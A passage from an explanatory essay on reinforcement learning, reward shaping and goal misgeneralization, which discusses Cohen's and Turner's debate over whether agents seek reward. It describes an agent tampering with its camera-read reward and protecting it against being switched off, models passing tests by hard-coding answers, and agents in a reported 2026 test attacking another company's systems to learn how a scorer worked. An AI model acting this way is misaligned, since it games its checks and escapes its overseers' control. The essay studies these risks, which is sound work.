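As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two numbers are the same. If the box shows 0.4, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.4. Like the news that the pebble collector can run a quarry, such observations don't change the odds, even if there are a million of them.

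The data cannot separate the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis because the signal is already perfectly accurate. An inaccurate signal would be worse. If the camera once misread a 0.4 as a 0.9, the agent would receive 0.9, which would count against the box hypothesis. The reward follows the camera whenever the two numbers differ, so no reward the agent receives can refute the camera hypothesis.

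The designers could try to correct the agent by covering the camera with a false number and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". Cohen points out that a modified camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence: reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. The agent might find this version less plausible because it is a little more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to study whether many such complications could make an agent disregard the hypothesis altogether.

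An agent could test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 0.9, the box hypothesis is false. Cohen says that both hypotheses are equally correct if the agent never interferes with the camera.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how plausible the camera hypothesis is and how long the agent has to use the answer. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and the experiment takes one step, which earns nothing. An agent with 1,000 steps left expects 600 from ordinary work. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance and runs the experiment first, it expects 0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 999, or about 639. If it gives the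 hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, running the experiment means giving up 0.6 for an expected gain of less than a millionth, so it should skip the experiment.

Cohen expects an advanced agent that has confirmed the camera hypothesis to protect the camera from any interference, including by people who might switch it off. If the agent cares about rewards far into the future, even a tiny increase in the chance of keeping them at the maximum would justify spending more resources on protection.

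This conclusion requires an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, can run an experiment that gives up little reward, and has some way to take control. It also requires that the box hypothesis not be far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start. Cohen thinks this last condition fails for a program that only plays chess, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. A chess program can therefore search for high predicted reward without considering its own reward channel.

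The argument also may not hold for agents designed differently. Cohen himself has constructed a theoretical agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when an agent has reason to tamper with its reward as a means to its goal. They describe design principles that together remove the reason to tamper with either the function that computes reward or the information that function receives. Holding paper in front of a camera is an example of tampering with the information.

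### Where Turner and Cohen disagree

Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner would say that a chess program pursues winning, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning, and he thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing. He prefers his own because it highlights how strong a built-in bias the program needs toward that belief. He doubts that ordinary training will produce such a strong bias in a program that acts in the wider world and has to understand cameras and computers anyway.

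Cohen and Turner also disagree about what an agent would do with the experiment's result. Cohen's idealized agent maximizes reward by construction, so when it learns that reward follows the camera, it changes its plans. A pebble collector of the kind Turner describes could run the same experiment, learn the same fact, and go on collecting pebbles, because it would treat the fact as information about how people train it rather than about what to pursue.

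Cohen expects agents like his own because he thinks useful agents will have to learn what to do as they go. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only if it treats something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. Similarly, a chatbot might learn to treat "perfect, that's great" from a user as a sign of success. Anything an agent can observe is a physical event, so the agent may be able to cause it without doing the task.

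That is a good reason to worry about agents that keep learning their goals from a signal while they work. It applies less to an agent whose goal became fixed during training, like the program that always goes to the right-hand end of the strip. Cohen sees this rigidity as a failure to consider hypotheses and expects it to limit an agent's capability. But such an agent might still be capable enough to be useful, or dangerous, if its goal suited most of the situations it met.

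Cohen also answers Turner's comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow and can test people only in circumstances that actually occur, so it has had little time to adapt them to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate circumstances that have not yet occurred and train the policy on them in advance. This could remove many goals that merely accompany reward, but only if the simulated situations separated those goals from reward. Training on a model that always showed the camera pointing at the box would not distinguish between Cohen's own two hypotheses.

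### Reward hacking as evidence

Language models often get high reward in ways that their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a working program might look up the tests and write code that just returns the expected answers. Many people have taken this as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner replies that the term covers two different behaviors. One is acting on the reward signal itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term for, among other things, a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. The other is finding an unintended way to do what earns reward, as when a model writes code to fit the tests. A model that pursues "make the tests pass" would do this without any interest in reward. Turner says nearly all observed cases are of the second kind. He also points to an experiment in which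 Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in well under 1% of trials.

The distinction protects his 2022 claim from most examples of reward hacking. But it does little to reassure a company that wants working programs, because a model that aims to pass tests can still cheat the company's customers. It also cannot show that the models don't want reward, since a reward-seeker would have behaved the same way in most of these cases.

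Turner has since become less confident. In 2022 he argued that an interest in reward would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knew what reward was. He withdrew that argument after realizing that language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. In the example with three weights, such a model starts with the third feature already working. He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

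A recent incident involving OpenAI's agents gives some evidence about what such systems pursue. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report that the agents attacked another company's systems during a test, apparently more to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked than to steal answers.

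This does not show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. They may have equated a passing score with completing the task, or treated it as a means to something else, and a test score need not be a reward in training. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. Even a written wish for a high score would fit several of these goals. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is hard to explain if each agent pursued only its own score.

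Turner has described a result that would count against his view. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not have both, across many kinds of task. It would also have to manipulate the signal directly, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

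## Exploration, reward shaping and internal rewards

An agent learns nothing useful from policy-gradient updates until some runs earn more reward than others. On a real beach, an untrained agent would have to find a pebble, grip it and carry it to the depot before earning any reward, and it might never do all of this by chance. Designers often add extra rewards to get learning started, and these can change which goal the agent acquires.

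### What it costs to wait for a reward

Suppose the path to the depot has 20 forks. At each fork, one turn is correct and the other ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it makes all 20 correct turns. An agent that turns at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million episodes, on average, to earn its first reward. Until then, the return G and the average return b are both 0. The update multiplies the gradient by G − b, so the policy's weights do not change.

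With a second reward halfway along, a random agent would make the first ten turns correctly about once in 1,024 episodes. After learning those turns, it would need about 1,024 more episodes to find the rest of the path, for a total of about 2,000. With a reward at every fork, an agent that remembered which turns were rewarded would make at most one mistake per fork, so it would reach the depot within 21 episodes. Neural networks learn more gradually, but they benefit for the same reason. Each extra fork doubles the exploration needed when there are no intermediate rewards, but adds only a little when every fork has one.

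Language models face the same difficulty when they train on problems that a program can check. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a mathematics task with a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the right answer a probability close to zero may never produce it, and so may never get a reward to learn from. The paper proposes a denser reward, such as one that is higher when the output needs fewer edits to match a target sequence. Pretraining can also help, because a model that already takes the right turn at each fork 90% of the time will get past all 20 forks about once in eight attempts.

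This problem complicates the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible when an agent needs many abilities to get much reward, but an untrained agent has none of those abilities. Pebbles are an easier case than the forks, because a clumsy agent can pick up one pebble and a skilled agent can collect thousands. If the reward were for founding a successful pebble-collecting corporation, a clumsy agent would have no such easy first step.

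Silver and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a long or infinite stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. They also respond to the concern that a reward signal may contain too little information. An agent can learn to predict future reward from what it observes, then use each prediction as a signal for learning earlier ones. It can also learn a model of its environment and use that to plan. Learning to predict reward still requires some reward to start from. An agent can learn a model of how doors and pebbles behave before it receives any reward, but it must still find out which outcomes are rewarded.

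### Added rewards that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate progress so that the agent learns faster, but it can easily go wrong. Suppose the program on the five-square strip earns 1 for reaching the berry, with γ = 0.9, and a designer tries to help it by adding a reward of 0.5 for every step to the right. Going straight to the berry now earns 0.73 for the berry and about 1.72 for the steps, or 2.45 in total. But going to square 4 and then moving back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever earns about 3.08, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the berry.

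Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this danger. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring the discount, the agent gains reward when its potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. The potential is 0 at the end of an episode.

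To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. If the run ends after T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) is left, and the last term is 0 because the end of an episode has no potential. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks toward 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials have some upper and lower limit. Therefore:

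shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on the agent's actions, so subtracting it lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

On the strip, the designer could set the potential of squares 1 to 4 equal to their numbers. A program that goes straight to the berry then receives extra rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −4, which add up to −1 after discounting. A program that steps back once, from square 2 to square 1, receives 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −4, which also add up to −1 after discounting. The return for going straight falls from 0.73 to −0.27, and the return for stepping back falls from 0.59 to −0.41, so going straight is still better by 0.14.

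Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which present the 1999 result, Klassen (2016) points out that the equation holds for every policy, so shaping with a potential also preserves nearly optimal policies. If a pebble collector that pursues grey pebbles falls short of the best return by 10 points in 1,000 without shaping, it falls short by exactly 10 points with it. A company therefore can't use this kind of shaping to make a proxy goal score worse relative to the best policy.

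Ideally, a state's potential would be the expected return from that state under the best policy. On the strip, the potentials of squares 1 to 4 would then be about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every step to the right would earn 0, while stepping back from square 2 would immediately earn about -0.15, so the program could learn which way to go from single steps. A designer who knew these numbers would have little need to train the program. In their experiments, Ng and colleagues instead used rough estimates, such as the number of steps left to reach the goal in a grid, adjusted for moves that went wrong by chance.

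### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent can get the same benefit without added rewards. His proof is about Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the algorithm shifts this estimate part of the way toward the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

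Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with all its estimates at 0, say, and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with each estimate equal to the state's potential Φ(s). Suppose both learners make the same first move and receive the same ordinary reward r. The gap between the old estimate and its target is then:

- **With shaping rewards:** r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × 0 − 0
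- **With different starting estimates:** r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. Wiewiora proves by induction that this remains true for as long as they have the same experiences. The second learner's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Nearly all the rules agents use to choose actions depend only on the differences between these actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike.

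Potential-based shaping is therefore a kind of prior, which makes some policies more likely than others before the reward has any effect. Suppose that an agent on the path with 20 forks starts with the same estimate for both turns at a fork, equal to 1/20 for each fork it has already passed. After seven correct turns, it expects 7/20 whichever way it goes. If it takes the wrong turn, the episode ends without reward, its estimate for that turn falls below 7/20, and next time it tries the other one. It learns from its failures long before it earns any reward, so it can learn the whole path in a few dozen episodes.

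This does not work for every learning algorithm. Plain REINFORCE uses the sum of all the rewards that follow an action. With no discounting, an agent that fails at the eighth fork will have received seven extra rewards of 1/20, followed by a penalty of 7/20 when the episode ends. At the third fork, the extra rewards that follow add up to −2/20 whether the agent turns the wrong way immediately or turns the right way and fails later. Unless the agent reaches the depot, the sum is therefore the same for a good turn as for a bad one. The penalty prevents the extra rewards from changing the ranking of policies, but with this algorithm it also removes most of their help.

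A badly chosen potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when an agent's starting estimates are too low, the time it takes to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When the estimates are too high, the time grows only polynomially in a deterministic environment. The agent lowers its estimate for each action it tries, so the untried actions look better and it goes on to try them.

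The guarantee concerns which policies are best. This does not settle which goal an agent acquires, because several policies may be equally good, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. Suppose a designer gives a higher potential to states near grey objects, because in training those are the round pebbles. The agent then starts out expecting more reward from grey things. If every round pebble in training is grey, nothing later in training will correct this expectation, even though the shaping has not changed the ranking of policies. Whether the agent would approach grey square pebbles depends on how it generalizes. Wiewiora's proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and such a table does not generalize. A neural network shares its weights across many states, so a shaping reward may also teach it to detect features, such as greyness, that it then uses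 elsewhere.

### Circling bicycles and boats

A year before Ng and colleagues published their theorem, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) described an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted in Klassen). The agent collected a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest. If the reward had been based on a potential that measured closeness to the goal, the agent would have lost as much by riding away as it gained by riding toward it.

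OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

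In these cases, the reward was wrong, and the agents found behavior that it favored. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal even though the reward in training was correct. An agent that perfectly adopted the goal of a high score would also have circled, so the boat's behavior in the lagoon does not show which goal, if any, it had. It might have pursued points or targets, or merely learned to steer in a circle at that spot. OpenAI could have tested this by moving the targets, or by leaving them in place and no longer giving points for them.

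OpenAI suggested that the boat could have learned from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, or that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also suggested training an agent on many racing games so that it could infer what such games usually reward. That might backfire, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road could wrongly infer that the penalty is always small.

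### Shaping in larger systems

AlphaZero was trained without reward shaping. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This could work partly because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In a game between two beginners, one of them usually wins, so even random play gave AlphaZero wins and losses to compare.

Many other systems have had more help. OpenAI Five, an AI system that played the team video game Dota 2, learned from a reward with several hand-chosen parts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes the system, devotes an appendix to their weights.

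Researchers now shape rewards for language models that act as agents. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains teams of these agents with a different hand-made reward for each kind of task. For path planning, the reward uses the length of the shortest route. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, it uses rules of thumb for recognizing deadlocks, such as a box stuck in a corner. For comparison, the paper also uses a simpler design that rewards the whole team for success and each agent only for giving its actions in a valid format. It describes this design as significantly more general, since nobody has to work out what progress looks like in each new task.

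Some of this work builds directly on potentials. *SHAPE* (2026) gives each stretch of a model's reasoning a potential, an estimate of how promising the solution is so far, and rewards changes in it. It reports better results with significantly fewer tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. But the sum above cancels only because the shaping rewards and the return share one fixed discount. The discount in *SHAPE* varies with length, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) mentions another condition, that the potential must stay fixed and depend only on the current state. This is hard to meet for a method whose scores come from a model that is still learning.

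*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives up the guarantee more openly. Its method splits an attempt at a task into segments, measures after each one how well the attempt so far matches a reference solution, and rewards the improvement. These rewards work like a potential until the end of the attempt, when a true potential would cancel everything a failed attempt had earned. This method instead leaves those rewards in place as partial credit. As with the 20 forks, that credit lets an algorithm that uses total rewards learn from failure.

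Partial credit can also change which policy is best. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and partial progress earns proportional credit. A policy that always gets 90% of the way but never finishes averages 0.9 per attempt, while one that finishes half the time and otherwise gets nowhere averages 0.5. If only finished tasks counted, the first policy would earn 0 and the second would still average 0.5. This may rarely matter in practice, because a model that reliably gets 90% of the way can often learn the last step. It would matter for a task whose last step is much harder than the others, or one that a model can appear to have nearly completed without doing any useful work.

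*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that every added part of a reward gives the model something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. But sparse rewards can still be hacked. In one task in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a model earned its reward if a target sequence appeared anywhere in its output. The researchers had to add a length penalty because the model could otherwise keep generating text until the target appeared.

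Shaping may also affect the goals of an agent that never exploits it. A shaping reward arrives earlier and more often than the final reward. If agents tend to learn whatever goal correlates most consistently with reward, as Ngo and colleagues expect, then an agent rewarded for each step toward a pebble may come to value approaching pebbles as well as collecting them. The designers' mistakes were obvious in the bicycle and boat examples, but an agent that slightly valued the intermediate steps for their own sake could do well throughout training and show this only where the steps no longer led to the goal.

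### Internal rewards for limited agents

So far, shaping has looked like a risk that designers take to speed up learning. Researchers have also asked which reward a designer should choose if she cares only about the final result. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a search problem. The designer has an objective F, which they call fitness, and scores the agent's whole lifetime by it. The agent never has to see F. It learns from an internal reward r, and the designer looks for the r that leads to the most fitness:

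r* = the reward function r with the highest expected value of F(h)

In this formulation, called the optimal reward problem, h is the full history of the agent's lifetime of learning from r in an environment drawn at random from some set.

The designer could use fitness as the reward, so the best internal reward is always at least as good as fitness. The best internal reward would be no better than fitness for an agent that could work out the best policy instantly. But a real agent has limited time and spends much of its life learning, so a different reward can help it by leading it to useful experience.

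Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated animal in a grid of four connected rooms. Two corners of the grid hold boxes, and a closed box may contain food. To eat, the animal has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the animal lives for 20,000 steps, and no box contains food for the first 10,000. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions and measured how much the animal ate with each.

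The most successful reward function gave the animal +0.5 or +0.3 when it had just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. When it was hungry, it usually received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 while a box was opening, so opening even an empty box reduced the penalty. The animal spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes, and when the food arrived it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes. With the best reward based only on eating, the animal tended to loiter near one box and wait for it to close.

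Some of the other reward functions made the animal keep the boxes open even more of the time, but then it did not stop to eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found a similarly delicate balance in an earlier experiment with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only eating, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04 per step, and only a fairly narrow range around it helped. If the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the animal kept drinking at the expense of eating.

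Unlike a potential, these internal rewards can change which policy is best. Their success also depends on the agent's limitations, so the best internal reward for one agent could be a poor choice for a more capable successor. A faster learner might need no reward for opening boxes, and a much more capable agent given the same reward might find a way to earn more from boxes than from food.

Silver and colleagues concede in a footnote that the internal reward may differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal. They cite the 2010 paper, and Satinder Singh is an author of both. Using an internal reward adds a step between a designer's objective and her agent's goal. She or an automatic search derives the internal reward from her objective, and training on that reward produces an agent with some goal of its own. The boxes experiment shows that the internal reward can differ from the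 objective even when the search succeeds completely. Training can add another difference, since an animal that learned to open boxes in the corners might have been pursuing boxes or corners.

### What evolution shows

Evolution is the main natural example of the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver and colleagues suggest viewing reproductive success as a reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. They add that selection for fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward may explain how the baby develops an adult's abilities.

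Animals pursue many things besides reproduction. Singh and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which, under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar place than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in this curiosity because it helped animals to reproduce. Psychologists once tried to explain it as learned, because exploring had led to food or comfort in the past. But children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn this, and exploring keeps its appeal even when it no longer leads to such benefits.

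Turner used the comparison with evolution to argue that trained agents need not seek reward. Many people who worry about the goals of AI systems see the same comparison as a warning. Animals want things that used to lead to offspring, such as food, sex, status and new experiences. People use contraception even though they understand how reproduction works, so the intelligence that evolution produced does not bring their goals back into line with reproduction. If training resembles evolution, an intelligent agent could likewise end up with a goal that used to accompany reward but no longer does.

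Critics reply that training does not resemble evolution in the way this argument needs. Evolution selects genomes, which help to build brains along with their internal rewards and ways of learning. Each brain then learns during its lifetime from those rewards, not from reproduction. On this view, training an AI system should be compared to one person's life, and its reward to something like the pleasure of eating or company. People do generally come to pursue what gives them such pleasures. Their use of contraception shows only that they do not pursue reproduction, which never served as their reward.

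The critics can also point out that training uses more detailed feedback than natural selection does. Selection depends on roughly how many descendants each life led to, and it works only by making some genes more common. A training algorithm can adjust every weight in a network after each batch of experience, and developers can study the result and train it again. This gives developers a far better chance of removing a proxy goal, provided that training includes situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

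I would give the critics most of the argument about training itself.

The optimal reward framework supports their distinction because it has two nested searches. Evolution searches for a good reward function, and each animal searches for good behavior under the reward function it has. Evolution is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent will adopt the reward it trains on.

It is better evidence about the people who choose that reward. Developers also run an outer search when they try different rewards and shaping terms and keep whichever produces the most successful model. Like evolution, this search can settle on an internal reward for something other than what it selects for, as happened with the boxes. Developers, however, can read the resulting reward function and ask what a more capable agent would do with it.

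The critics' reply also makes evolution harder to use as an example for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. If the reward was reproduction, it produced intelligence without making reproduction the animals' overriding goal. The animals' goals match the rewards much better if the rewards were hunger, curiosity and the other drives. But evolution found those rewards through a very long search, so they are poor evidence that a reward as simple as one point per pebble would have been enough.

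## What the agent brings to training: priors and pretraining

Two agents can receive the same rewards for the same behavior and still end up with different goals, because they differed when training began. An agent's prior includes its network's architecture, its initial weights, any pretraining, and the starting estimates that Wiewiora showed to be equivalent to shaping. When several policies earn the same reward, the prior helps determine which one training produces.

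### Two features that always agree

A program plays a game in which it moves left or right to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always beside the right wall. The policy detects two features of a move, whether it goes toward the coin and whether it goes toward the right wall. Each feature has a weight, and a move's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The program moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for right minus the score for left.

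During training, a move to the right has both features and a move to the left has neither. Each policy-gradient update therefore changes both weights by the same amount. In the first row of the table, the coin weight starts at 0 and the wall weight at 0.5, and the second row reverses these values. Training adds 2 to every weight.

| Starting weights (coin, wall) | Final weights (coin, wall) | Chance of moving right in training | Chance of moving right when the coin is on the left |
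|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 | 2, 2.5 | 99% | 62% |
| 0.5, 0 | 2.5, 2 | 99% | 38% |

The two programs have the same chance of moving right at every stage of training, so they earn the same expected return. They differ only when the coin and the wall are on opposite sides. More training of the same kind would not change this, because both weights would grow by the same amount and the gap between them would stay at 0.5.

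A single informative episode could close that gap. If the coin were on the left and the first program happened to reach it, an update with the same settings as in the pebble example (b = 0.5 and λ = 1) would raise the coin weight and lower the wall weight by 0.31 each. The program would then slightly favor the coin, with a 53% chance of going left.

Architecture can create a larger bias than the starting weights do. Suppose both weights start at 0, but the network detects the wall twice as strongly as the coin because the wall is bigger. The wall's weight then grows twice as fast. When the coin's weight reaches 2, the wall's weight reaches 4, and the wall's doubled signal adds 8 to the score. With the coin on the left, the program goes right more than 99% of the time. This bias also grows as training continues. Researchers have seen an agent run past the coin in CoinRun, a video game with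 a similar layout.

### A perfect planner with a bad prior

Greater intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will outgrow its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even AIXI, the idealized planner that considers every computable environment, can fail to do so.

AIXI begins with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and typically more to those that a short program can describe. How short a program is depends on the programming language. For an agent that only makes predictions, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But AIXI also acts, and its actions determine what evidence it sees.

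Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "pick up only grey pebbles".
2. Describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
3. Give that environment a weight of 1/2, and give the original mixture of all computable environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

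As long as AIXI follows π, both parts of this prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change its belief in hell. Leike and Hutter scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Deviating from π earns 0 if hell is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure of hell and expects less than 0.01 from deviating. It will keep following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

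The resulting behavior can be very poor. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a binary sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third digit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI follows π and does worse than random guessing.

AIXI still maximizes expected reward in this example, by construction. The prior has changed AIXI's beliefs about how to get reward. An observer who offered it white and grey pebbles would conclude that it pursued greyness, and would have little reason to doubt this until grey pebbles became so scarce that AIXI had almost no expected reward left to lose.

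The theorem shows only that some priors have this effect. Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural. They also note exceptions. Threats of hell cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that plans far enough ahead eventually learns to act optimally. Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

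Trained networks are not planners of this kind, and they usually act with some randomness, so they sometimes try actions their priors disfavor. The theorem gives no estimate of how strong their priors are. But in trained networks too, a prior can prevent its own correction, as when a language model almost never produces the answers that would be rewarded.

### Mathematics gains from random rewards

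Language models have unusually rich priors because they learn to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark.

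| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, whose scores stayed about level or fell.

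Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it had no way to run it, and those answers were right more often than the others. After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any further training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

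Random rewards can strengthen a habit, which is surprising because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Random rewards should therefore push each habit up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, which limits how far an update can move the probability of each token.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of clipping with numbers. If clipping allows a token's probability to change by 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push the probability back up if it falls below this range and back down if it rises above it, and the two effects roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, it can leave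 this range only at the bottom, so the net push is upward and the model becomes more likely to write what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, and some runs improved while others got worse, depending on chance.

Wu and colleagues agree that clipping favors likely tokens, but they think it mostly brought out memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero, which strongly suggests that its pretraining data included MATH-500.

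They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues' own results were similar on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewards for anything other than correct answers changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

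Some of the original gain may not have involved mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better without the chat format used in training, so part of the apparent learning was adjustment to that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu complain more broadly that several papers in this area, including this one, report starting scores that differ from official or standardized ones.

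Researchers still disagree about why training on random rewards can raise a model's scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three possible explanations, which are clipping, contamination and stronger models benefiting more. It considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. The arithmetic test is good evidence that random rewards do not teach mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that memorization explains all of the gains, because long decimal calculations give a model less opportunity to use any other good habits it has. Shao and colleagues now say that large gains from random rewards can occur without any real improvement in capability.

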